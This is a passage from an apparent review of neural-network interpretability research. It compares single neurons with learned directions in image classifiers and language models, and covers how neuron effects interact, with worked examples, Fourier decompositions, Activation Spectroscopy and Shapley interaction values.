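The researchers fitted a formula of this kind to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the input at every layer with those from the formula. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

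Researchers have also edited a model's activations by subtracting the vector for a word in one role and adding the vector for the same word in another. When they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model usually responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

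Most of the models the researchers tested for this seem to combine words and positions by a general rule, rather than giving each pair of a word and a role, such as "cats as subject", its own unrelated direction. Separate directions could produce the same sums, but a model would need an enormous number of them. To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers left out some pairs when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place. For most of the models, the formula still predicted the missing pairs much better than it could have if each pair had an unrelated direction.

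This is strong evidence that sums of directions can represent structure, because the researchers replaced and edited activations as well as reading them. However, they had to propose the roles themselves, and most of the inputs followed fixed templates. A formula that works may also contain distinctions that are absent from the model. Within these limits, the contributions of the word–role pairs add, but what a word contributes depends on its role.

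## Do directions explain a network better than single neurons?

In image classifiers, single neurons match recognisable concepts much better than random directions do. Directions that researchers fit to a network's activations are modestly easier for people to recognise than single neurons. It is less clear that they account for more of what the network does, because many tests use only the images that activate a neuron or direction most strongly.

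### Random directions

In the early 2010s, researchers often interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions. They used images from outside the training data and tested two networks: AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits.

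The top images for single neurons and for random directions looked equally coherent. In the digit network, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke near the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the meaning in a network's later layers. However, they judged the images by eye, without a count or a score.

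The images with the highest readings along a direction can make it look pure when it is mixed. Suppose a layer has one neuron for dogs and one for cars. Pictures of dogs give activations from (8, 0) to (10, 0), pictures of cars give (0, 8) to (0, 10), and all other pictures give (0, 0). Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two neurons, the readings are 6.4 to 8 for dogs, 4.8 to 6 for cars, and 0 for everything else. The top images are therefore all dogs, as they are for the dog neuron, and someone who looked only at those images would miss the cars and call this a direction for dogs.

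The images that activate a single neuron most strongly can also give a misleading picture of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its effect on the network, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest.

### Rotating AlexNet's axes

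In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) scored how well neurons in convolutional networks matched concepts, rather than judging the match by eye. A neuron in these networks applies the same weights at every position in an image and so produces a map of activations. The researchers marked the regions where each neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the pixels labelled with each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one.

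A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the neuron's region and the concept's region each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough, because the two regions together cover 192 pixels and 8/192 is about 0.042.

Zhou and colleagues used this score to test two explanations for interpretable neurons. Rotating the axes should not change the number of detectors if almost any direction in a layer is interpretable, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, but should reduce it if training lines concepts up with neurons. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, they replaced the 256 neurons with 256 random weighted sums of them, still at right angles to each other. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less.

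The layer remained about as useful for recognising scenes after the rotation. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well even if one has many more interpretable neurons.

The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because they looked at different parts of the evidence. The top images for one rotated axis seemed to show heads very consistently, but over the whole set of images, the axis matched heads less well than a single neuron did. Szegedy and colleagues' method would have missed this difference.

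The rotation experiment shows that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but not that each concept has its own neuron. Suppose a concept's direction gives equal weight to five of the 256 neurons. Its overlap with each of the five is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Its overlap with a random axis is typically about 0.06, and the best of 256 random axes usually reaches about 0.19. Each of the five neurons would therefore match the concept better than any rotated axis, although the concept is spread over all five.

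### Why neuron axes can be special

A layer has a privileged basis if something about the network makes concepts more likely to line up with particular axes. This usually happens because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network without any nonlinearity. Two layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ turn an input *x* into *W*₂*W*₁*x*. If a matrix *O* rotates the first layer's activations, the second layer can reverse the rotation:

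*W*₂*O*⁻¹*OW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The output is the same for every rotation, so nothing favours one set of axes over another, and a single neuron could represent anything.

ReLU changes this because it acts differently along the neurons' own axes than along any others. If the totals entering two ReLU neurons are (3, −1), ReLU gives (3, 0). Now suppose a rotation of about 53° first turns (3, −1) into (1, −3). ReLU then gives (1, 0), and reversing the rotation gives (0.6, 0.8) instead of (3, 0). A network that has learned to use ReLU along the neurons' own axes therefore can't freely exchange them for new ones.

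Brown and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer's totals before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the later ones, then repeated the process for each subsequent layer. Even after retraining, error rose about as much as it did when they gave the frozen layers random weights.

The AlexNet experiment is consistent with this. Rotation barely affected performance there because Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations after the nonlinearity, and the next step was a weighted sum, which can reverse a rotation. The neuron axes therefore matter for what a layer computes, but later layers can use its output just as well along other axes.

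*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the nonlinearity is responsible. It used activation functions whose special directions seldom coincided with the neuron axes. According to a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), the activations tended to line up with the function's directions even when those directions moved. A function can also have no special directions, for example if it shrinks every point by an amount that depends only on the point's distance from zero. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) proposes functions of this kind, which give no neuron a special status.

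Interpretable features tend to align with single neurons, but training methods can weaken this tendency. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each neuron's activations during training. Zhou and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained with it had considerably fewer interpretable neurons than one trained without it, although its accuracy was slightly higher. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

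### Do brains and networks share the same axes?

If neuron axes matter, similar neurons might appear in different networks, and perhaps in different brains. Common methods for comparing two populations of neurons can't detect this, because they ignore rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that ignores the order of the neurons but not rotation. It pairs the neurons of one network with those of another so that their responses to the same inputs are as similar as possible:

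*s* = max over *P* of Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron *i* in one network and neuron *j* in the other, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair. The weights add up to 1, and each neuron in a network gets an equal share. If the networks differ in size, a neuron's share can be split among several partners. If they are the same size, *s* is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

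Suppose a network has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. If a second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, *s* is 1. If the second network's activations are instead those of the first rotated by 45°, *s* is 0.71. A measure that ignores rotation would treat the two networks as identical in both cases.

With this measure, Khosla and Williams found that individual neurons' responses matched better than chance in the deep layers of artificial networks and in brains. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues found consistent axes between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. They also report that these axes keep fewer neurons active, need less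 wiring to later neurons and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

These results seem to conflict with a second finding by Brown and colleagues, who trained the same kind of network from different random starting weights and looked for the best one-to-one pairing of neurons. In all but the narrowest networks, the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones. Copying the first two blocks of layers from one network into another made their later layers much more alike. The studies used different measures and baselines, and both could be right if some neurons recur across networks but many don't.

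Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help performance in another abstract, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching a reference network's neurons in a chosen layer and others for not matching them. The matching networks were more accurate whichever layer was chosen, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. This supports the idea that some axes work better than others, but the reward for not matching could have harmed the networks in other ways. The measure of matching is also affected by differences in the population as a whole, so the non-matching networks may have learned worse representations and not just different axes.

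### Forty-two components or 2,782 neurons

A tougher test for neurons is to compare them with directions chosen to summarise the activations well. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared them with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They judged explanations by completeness, meaning how accurately they reflect what the network does, and interpretability, meaning how much sense they make to people. The equation for a layer is the most complete explanation possible, but almost nobody could learn anything from it. Many methods are less complete in order to be easier to understand. Dey and colleagues argue that explaining AlexNet through its neurons is both less complete and less interpretable than explaining it through principal components.

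Their best-known result is about fc1, the first layer of AlexNet in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. It has 4,096 neurons. The first 42 principal components, about 1% of the total, explain 80% of the variance in its activations. Reaching 80% with individual neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance, or 68% of the layer.

Dey and colleagues also removed components or neurons from each layer, starting with those of highest variance, and measured AlexNet's accuracy at classifying photographs. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons.

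To test interpretability, the researchers chose points along each component or neuron axis and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. Each of 22 participants saw these series of patches in two versions, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, participants did better on average with components than with neurons. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer, in fc1, and in the similar layer after fc1.

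### Does the case against AlexNet's neurons hold up?

The variance result can't settle whether directions explain a network better than single neurons. Principal components maximise explained variance by construction, so any other set of 42 directions at right angles, including 42 single neurons, could at best explain the same amount.

A direction can explain much more variance than any single neuron even when every neuron has a clear meaning. Suppose ten neurons each detect a different part of a car, all have the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8 because the parts tend to appear together. The first principal component then explains (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10, or 82%, of the variance. By Dey and colleagues' measure, each neuron explains only 10%, so it takes eight neurons to reach 80%. Yet labels such as "wheel" and "door" describe the neurons perfectly, while the component only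 measures how much of a car is present.

The measure also counts only a neuron's own variance, not the variance it predicts in other neurons. In the car example, any one neuron could predict 64% of the variance of each of the others, and so about 68% of the total. Including this would raise a single neuron's share from 10% to 68%, compared with 82% for the component. Another problem is that Dey and colleagues recorded the totals before ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero before the next layer receives them. Some of the variance they counted therefore comes from differences between negative totals, which don't reach the next layer.

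The argument therefore depends on the ablation test and the user study. Ablation is better evidence than variance because it shows that the network uses the components. But removing 42 components from fc1 takes away 80% of the variance, and removing 42 neurons takes away far less, so we should expect removing the components to do more damage. Removing equal amounts of variance would show whether components matter more relative to the variance they carry. Dey and colleagues' comparison is better suited to measuring how much of the network's performance depends on the few items that a person has time to study. In most layers, performance depends more on those few components than on the same number of neurons.

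The user study measures whether images change smoothly along an axis, which differs slightly from whether someone can name what the axis represents. The choice of images may also favour components over single neurons. The distance between two points in fc1 depends on all 4,096 neurons, so changing one neuron's activation may hardly affect which patches are closest. A component with high variance accounts for much more of the distance, and moving along it will usually bring up different patches. Some neurons may therefore have looked incoherent because the method failed to isolate them.

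Even if principal components explained a network better than single neurons, that wouldn't show they are the right units. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the group, tested several methods on an artificial set of 28 edge-detecting filters that differed in three known ways: the angle of the edge, the spacing of its stripes, and which side was dark. Principal component analysis found the spacing and which side was dark but missed the angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require its directions to be at right angles, found all three.

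A newer argument for components is based on how networks learn. Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, tracked ResNet-50, a more modern image classifier, during training. The components with the most variance were almost complete after one pass through the data, and others took much longer, while neurons showed no clear division into early and late. Chen and Bonner conclude that components are the natural basis for understanding what such networks learn. But if each neuron's activity is a mixture of early and late components, its development will reflect an average of theirs, whatever the neuron represents. The order of learning during training also doesn't show which description of the finished network is easier to understand or more faithful.

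Dey and colleagues took measurements only from AlexNet, though their website shows pictures of components from three other networks. They limit their advice to "networks like AlexNet" and consider principal components far from ideal. They suggest using methods such as sparse autoencoders next.

### A larger test with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited a total of 481 people for three experiments that compared neurons with learned directions in ResNet50 and in VGG16, an older image classifier (*Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, 2024, revised March 2026).

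The researchers found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method rebuilds activations as a sum of learned directions, but neither the directions nor their strengths can be negative. That suits activations after ReLU, which can't be negative either. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

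Each participant worked with either neurons or directions. In each trial, the participant saw nine images on the right that activated a neuron or direction strongly and nine on the left that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, people could sometimes solve the task without recognising the pattern. If all the images on the left showed monkeys, for example, they could choose whichever new image didn't show a monkey. So in the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues matched the categories of the images on the left and right as closely as they could.

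| Experiment | Network | Correct with directions | Correct with neurons | Difference | Effect size *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points | 0.27 |
| 2 (matched categories) | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points | 0.42 |
| 3 (matched categories) | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points | 0.22 |

Each effect size is the test statistic *z* (3.12, 4.83 and 2.46) divided by the square root of the number of participants in the analysis (133, 130 and 129). The effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. All three differences are statistically significant, though the third is less so (*p* = 0.01).

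The percentages understate the difference, because people who don't recognise a pattern still guess correctly half the time. If everyone either recognised the pattern or guessed, participants in the second experiment recognised it in about 70% of trials with directions and 52% with neurons, so single neurons were often meaningful too.

The directions were also about as important to the networks' decisions as the neurons, judging by how sensitive the output was to small changes in each. People did better with directions from deeper layers (the correlation with depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the trend for neurons was weaker and not significant. ResNet50 seemed more interpretable than VGG16 when people saw directions, but there was no significant difference when they saw neurons.

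The study by Colin and colleagues is the best evidence that people find fitted directions easier to recognise than neurons in image classifiers, but it doesn't show that directions explain the network more completely. If a neuron responds to both apples and sports fields, a direction for apples will be easier to recognise but will leave out the sports fields. The study kept only one of the ten directions for each neuron, so a fair comparison would count the extra directions needed to cover everything the neuron does.

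### Measuring how far a direction is spread

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each learned direction followed a single neuron. In a layer of *p* neurons, the score for a direction *d* is

(√*p* − *S*)/(√*p* − 1)

where *S* is the sum of the direction's weights divided by its length. The score is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0 if every neuron has the same weight. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

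For a direction that weights *k* neurons equally and ignores the rest, *S* is √*k*. In a layer of 256 neurons, a score of 0.40 corresponds to 100 neurons and a score of 0.45 to about 86. Real weights are uneven, but the learned directions were clearly not just single neurons.

Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition, but the score measures how many neurons a direction involves and doesn't show how many concepts each neuron helps represent. The method also has only ten directions to describe a layer's activity on 300 images, so it has to combine neurons that tend to be active together, even if each has a clear meaning of its own. In the car example, it could produce one direction for all ten parts. Batch normalisation could also cause the difference, since ResNet50 uses it and the standard VGG16 doesn't.

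### Splitting one neuron into several directions

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, tried to separate a polysemantic neuron's concepts instead of keeping only the most common one. They studied a late layer of 2,048 neurons in the image classifier InceptionV3. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and grouped them by how similar the whole layer's activations were. They discarded outliers and groups of fewer than five images, then averaged the activations in each remaining group to get a direction.

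Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three images of net-like patterns. The method produced one direction for apples and another for sports, and dropped the net-like patterns because there were too few. Only 52 of the 100 images remained, so the two directions are easier to interpret partly because they leave out the images that didn't fit.

O'Mahony and colleagues then asked eight people, three of them experts, to judge directions from the layer's first eight neurons. The participants always spotted an image that belonged to a different direction, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. The groups of images had recognisable themes. But nobody judged single neurons in the same way, so the study doesn't measure how much the directions improve on single neurons. The method also selects groups for being different from each other, which makes odd images easier to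 spot.

The number of concepts depends on how finely one divides the images. One neuron responded to underwater scenes. The method split these scenes into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral when there was a strict limit on how different the images in a group could be, but gave a single underwater concept when the limit was looser. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously instead of dividing into separate items.

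### From image classifiers to language models

Comparing neurons with directions means different things in a language model's MLP layers and in its residual stream. In an MLP layer, as in AlexNet, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, which is a reason to expect some alignment with neurons. No such function acts on the axes of the residual stream. Finding that directions explain the residual stream better than its axes do is therefore little evidence about whether MLP neurons are interpretable.

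The residual stream's axes may still not be entirely arbitrary. Brown and colleagues point to evidence that some language models have unusually large activations along particular axes. Principal component analysis would probably pick out those axes first because of their variance, even if they had little to do with recognisable concepts, so Dey and colleagues' method is risky to copy.

We also can't tell from the vision studies how large the advantage of directions would be for text. A language model handles far more concepts than an image classifier with a fixed list of categories, so more concepts might share each neuron. But it also has many more neurons, which could offset this, and results from two or three image classifiers don't show which effect is larger. Colin and colleagues describe one earlier comparison in a language model, in which learned directions were much easier to interpret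 than neurons. It covered only 162 neurons and directions, all rated by a single author of the study.

More recent work on language models is more favourable to neurons. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. This is consistent with the vision results, because people may recognise the top examples for a direction more easily even when a list of neurons accounts for as much of the model's behaviour as an equally long list of directions.

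## When does explaining neurons one at a time leave something out?

Explaining neurons one at a time is enough if each neuron's effect on the output stays the same whatever the other neurons do. If it doesn't, the separate explanations leave out how the neurons' effects depend on each other, even if every explanation is correct. Directions don't capture this dependence either, because they only show how neurons encode a concept together.

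### When separate explanations are enough

Separate explanations are complete when a layer's effect on the output is a sum with one term per neuron:

*F*(*a*) = *c* + *g*₁(*a*₁) + *g*₂(*a*₂) + …

Each *g* can be any curve. For example, a neuron could raise the output until its activation reaches 5 and lower it after that. A concept could also be spread over a hundred neurons. Someone who knew every curve could still predict the output for any activations by adding up the terms.

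Now suppose the output is the product *a*₁*a*₂. Raising *a*₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3 if *a*₂ is 3 and has no effect if *a*₂ is 0, so no curve for the first neuron alone can describe its effect. A researcher could report the average effect, but it would be wrong in most cases.

Each neuron in a transformer's MLP layer adds its own contribution to the residual stream, and interactions arise when later layers process the total. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interaction between a component and the parts of the network that bypass it is limited by the size of the change in each and by how sharply the later computation curves. If the curvature stays about the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to about a quarter. Effects that look additive when researchers make small changes can therefore stop adding up when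 they make large ones.

### Splitting a function into single effects and interactions

For neurons that are either on or off, a Fourier expansion separates single effects from interactions exactly. Write −1 for on and 1 for off, for the output as well as the neurons. Any function of *n* neurons is then

*f*(*x*) = Σ *f̂*(*S*) ∏ *xᵢ*

where the sum runs over every set *S* of neurons and the product runs over the neurons in *S* (for the empty set, the product is 1). With two neurons, A and B, there are four terms: a constant, one for A, one for B, and one for the pair. The coefficient *f̂*(*S*) is the average, over all 2ⁿ on/off patterns, of the output times the product for that set.

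XOR, which is on when exactly one neuron is on, gives the following:

| A | B | Output | Output × A | Output × B | Output × A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off (1) | off (1) | off (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on (−1) | off (1) | on (−1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| off (1) | on (−1) | on (−1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| on (−1) | on (−1) | off (1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coefficients for A and B are both zero, and the coefficient for the pair is 1. Switching A always changes the output, so a test of A alone would show that it matters. But switching A on turns the output on half the time and off the other half, depending on the state of B.

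If all patterns are equally common, the squares of the coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the variance of the output. The single neurons' share of that total is therefore the *R*² of the best additive explanation. That share is zero for XOR. For AND (on when both neurons are on) and OR (on when at least one is), every coefficient is ½ or −½, so single neurons account for two-thirds of the variance and the pair for the rest. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) treats these shares as a distribution over group sizes. A high average means that much of the function depends on large groups.

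### Redundant neurons can look useless

If both neurons in an OR are on, switching off either one alone doesn't change the output, so a standard ablation test misses both, as in the earlier example of two components that copied the same input. The Fourier coefficients are still nonzero because they also average over cases where one neuron is off and the other determines the output. Whether a test misses a redundant neuron therefore depends on the state in which researchers test it.

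The best-studied case in a language model involves attention heads rather than neurons. Attention heads are the separate units within an attention layer. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, prefers "Mary". Three heads called name movers help write that name to the output. But Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

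Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant component in the intact network. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient (the effect of a tiny change) and no effect when removed alone, so no score based only on those three measurements could tell them apart.

A second way to test a component is to restore its original activation while the network processes a different prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran both tests on every head in GPT-2 small. Replacing one name mover's activation with its activation from a prompt with other names lowered the preference for the right name by 0.29. Restoring only that head's original activation while the network processed the other prompt raised the preference by 2.58. The difference, −2.28, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the two tests'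 rankings of the heads on this task had a correlation of only 0.15.

Whether attention heads help or hurt can also depend on which other heads are intact. Researchers had earlier identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Removing the other 118 lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the two kinds of test to sort connections in GPT-2 small. Connections that act like AND show up when researchers remove them from a working network, those that act like OR show up when researchers restore them to a disrupted one, and those whose effects add show up in both tests. The OR connections mostly came from components with the same job, as expected of backups, while the AND connections came from components with different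 jobs. The additive connections contributed most to the output. However, the sorting depends on how many connections each test selects. The components were also attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the results don't show how often single neurons act in each way.

### Two meanings of "combination"

A direction gives each neuron a fixed weight, regardless of the other neurons' activity. It can therefore represent a concept that many neurons encode together, but not an interaction in which one neuron's effect depends on another's activity. A sparse autoencoder could find the right direction for every concept in a layer without revealing that the output is the XOR of two of them.

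"Studying neurons in combination" can mean two things. One is to look for weighted sums that encode concepts, using methods such as difference of means. The other is to find out what happens when several neurons change together, which requires data on different combinations of their states.

The choice of directions can still affect how much interaction remains. For two neurons with activations of 0 or 1, XOR equals (*a* − *b*)², so an explanation could use the single direction *a* − *b*. Similarly, the product *ab* equals ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²)/4, so two neurons that interact can be rewritten as two directions that don't. Both explanations must also include the fact that the network squares the values along these directions, because the squaring accounts for the interaction between the neurons.

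*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests how far the effects of learned directions add up. For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala took the 16 most active directions from a sparse autoencoder and measured the output after removing various subsets. They fitted an additive formula to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. In all 18 combinations of three models and six tasks, the effects of the learned directions were closer to additive than those of random directions covering the same part of activation space. On a grammar task in the model Mistral-7B, the formula typically left about 2% of the variance unexplained for learned directions and 12% for random ones.

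Adding a term for each pair of directions raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.978 to 0.996, so the directions did interact, but only slightly. The interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues steered a model with combinations of 16 published directions and measured the effect on a set of exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pair terms reduced this to 39%. The effects of individual directions would therefore be a poor basis for predicting what happens when many are used at once.

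### Activation Spectroscopy

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) presents a way to search for interacting groups of neurons without testing every group. The method records which neurons in a layer are on or off for many inputs, treats the rest of the network as a function from these patterns to one output score, and looks for sets of neurons with large Fourier coefficients in that function.

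The search builds on the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which was devised for cryptography. It divides the possible sets of neurons into those that contain the first neuron and those that don't, then uses samples to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each half. It discards a half if its sum is below a threshold, divides what remains according to the second neuron, and so on. Suppose the output is the XOR of A and B, and a third neuron, C, is irrelevant. The algorithm discards every set without A, then every set without B, then every set with C, which leaves only {A, B}.

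In real networks, most on/off patterns never occur. Reing and colleagues set the function to zero for those patterns, so that only observed ones count. But neurons can then become interchangeable. In one of their examples, only four of the 32 patterns of five neurons occur. In those four, neurons 3 and 4 both match the product of neurons 1 and 2, while neuron 5 never changes. The output matches neuron 3. Eight sets then have equally large coefficients, ranging from neuron 3 alone to all five neurons.

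The method adds a neuron to a set only if the neuron isn't redundant with some combination of those already in it, to avoid reporting complicated sets when a simple one is enough. This makes the results easier to read, but the method can't determine which of the equivalent sets the network uses. The recorded patterns would be the same whether the network used neuron 3 directly or computed the XOR of neurons 1 and 2.

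Reing and colleagues first tested the method on a function whose coefficients they knew. It has four inputs, and its output is 1 if the last two inputs are both 1, or if the four values never rise or never fall from first to last. The coefficient for the last two inputs as a pair has magnitude 5/8, compared with 1/8 for each single input. By the variance formula, the four single inputs together explain only about 6% of this function.

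They then compared estimates of each input's importance with the true values, defined by how often flipping the input changes the output. The distances below range from 0 (perfect) to 1. A distance of 0.156 means that the estimate assigned 15.6% of the total importance to the wrong inputs.

| Method | Network built by hand | Trained network | One constant input added | 96 noise inputs, 1,000 samples | 96 noise inputs, 50 samples |
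|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Spectroscopy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | too slow | too slow |
| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |

(Integrated gradients and saliency both estimate importance from how the output responds to small changes in the inputs.)

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the test favors a method that estimates Fourier coefficients. The "true" importance of an input equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all the sets that contain it. The other methods are designed to measure something else, and they were also quite close to the target on the trained network, the more realistic case.

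It's also debatable whether a constant input should count as unimportant, because a network can depend on a signal that never varies. The neurons that Yavuz tested on questions about capital cities hardly varied but still affected the answer. Activation Spectroscopy would filter out such a neuron if it were perfectly constant.

### From digits to a language model

Reing and colleagues first applied the method to the input pixels of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The important pixels for distinguishing 0 from 8 were in the bar across the middle of the 8, and those for distinguishing 1 from 7 were mostly in the top bar of the 7. When the network had to tell all ten digits apart, the important pixels instead traced each digit's outline.

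They also looked at a hidden layer in networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With more dropout, the method found smaller sets and more redundant neurons. This makes sense because a network can't rely on a large group whose members are often missing, and it benefits from spares. So training can affect how far a network's neurons need to be explained together.

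The last test used RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained further to classify the emotion in a sentence. In one MLP layer, the method found sets of up to four neurons. For 32.4% of 6,400 sentences, changing at least one of the sets altered the model's classification. But changing a single neuron led to a different classification from changing its whole set in only 0.96% of cases. In one such case, changing neuron 700 altered the classification of a sentence about a horror podcast, while changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not.

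In that example, neurons cancelled each other's effects, so testing neuron 700 alone would have been misleading. Such interactions seem to have rarely decided the classification, given the 0.96% figure, but they could have changed the underlying scores more often.

Treating activations as on or off also loses information. In the three-neuron code with graded activations, a dog and a car gave (2, 1, 1), and a dog and a boat would give (1, 2, 1). Both become (1, 1, 1) if each neuron can only be on or off. Reing and colleagues report that in all their experiments, each on/off pattern corresponded to one set of activations, but they are unsure whether this holds in general. Their result isn't very reassuring, because 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible on/off patterns. A sample of a few thousand inputs might never produce the same pattern twice, even if the network relied heavily on how active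 each neuron was.

### Shapley values and interaction values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. If the players are neurons, one switches them on one at a time in a random order, and a neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes. Very different functions can give the same values. (In this table, the output is 1 for on and 0 for off.)

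| Output | Shapley value of each neuron | Interaction value of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | ½ | 0 |
| A AND B | ½ | 1 |
| A OR B | ½ | −1 |
| A XOR B | 0 | −2 |

With AND, the second neuron to switch on gets all the credit, and with OR the first one does, so each neuron averages ½ in both cases. The interaction value in the last column separates them. For neurons *i* and *j* in a layer of *n*, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula as

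*φᵢⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!] × [*v*(*S*, *i*, *j*) − *v*(*S*, *i*) − *v*(*S*, *j*) + *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of other neurons that are already on, |*S*| is its size, and *v* is the output when only the listed neurons are on. The second bracket is the interaction between *i* and *j* when the neurons in *S* are on, and the first bracket is the weight of that interaction in the average.

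A positive value usually means that the neurons do more together than separately, and a negative value usually means that they are redundant. The ablation formula gives the opposite sign for these pairs because it starts with both neurons on. XOR is an exception because its value is negative even though neither neuron can replace the other.

Averaging can also hide interactions among more than two neurons. Suppose the output is on when at least two of three neurons are on. If C is off, A and B act like AND, with an interaction of 1. If C is on, they act like OR, with an interaction of −1. The formula weights the two cases equally, so the interaction value for A and B is zero, as it is for the other pairs. Showing that the function isn't additive requires a three-way interaction value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an extension to larger sets, the Shapley–Taylor index.

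### Do neurons in language models interact?

The few direct tests of MLP neurons have mostly found that their effects are nearly additive. In the most thorough tests, Yavuz studied groups of twelve neurons and found that few pairs interacted strongly. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were largest in late layers, but the total interaction for a prompt hardly correlated with how much the single-neuron effects had missed (0.20 and 0.18), so the researchers kept an additive ranking. With only 16 prompts, though, the test could easily have failed to detect a moderate correlation.

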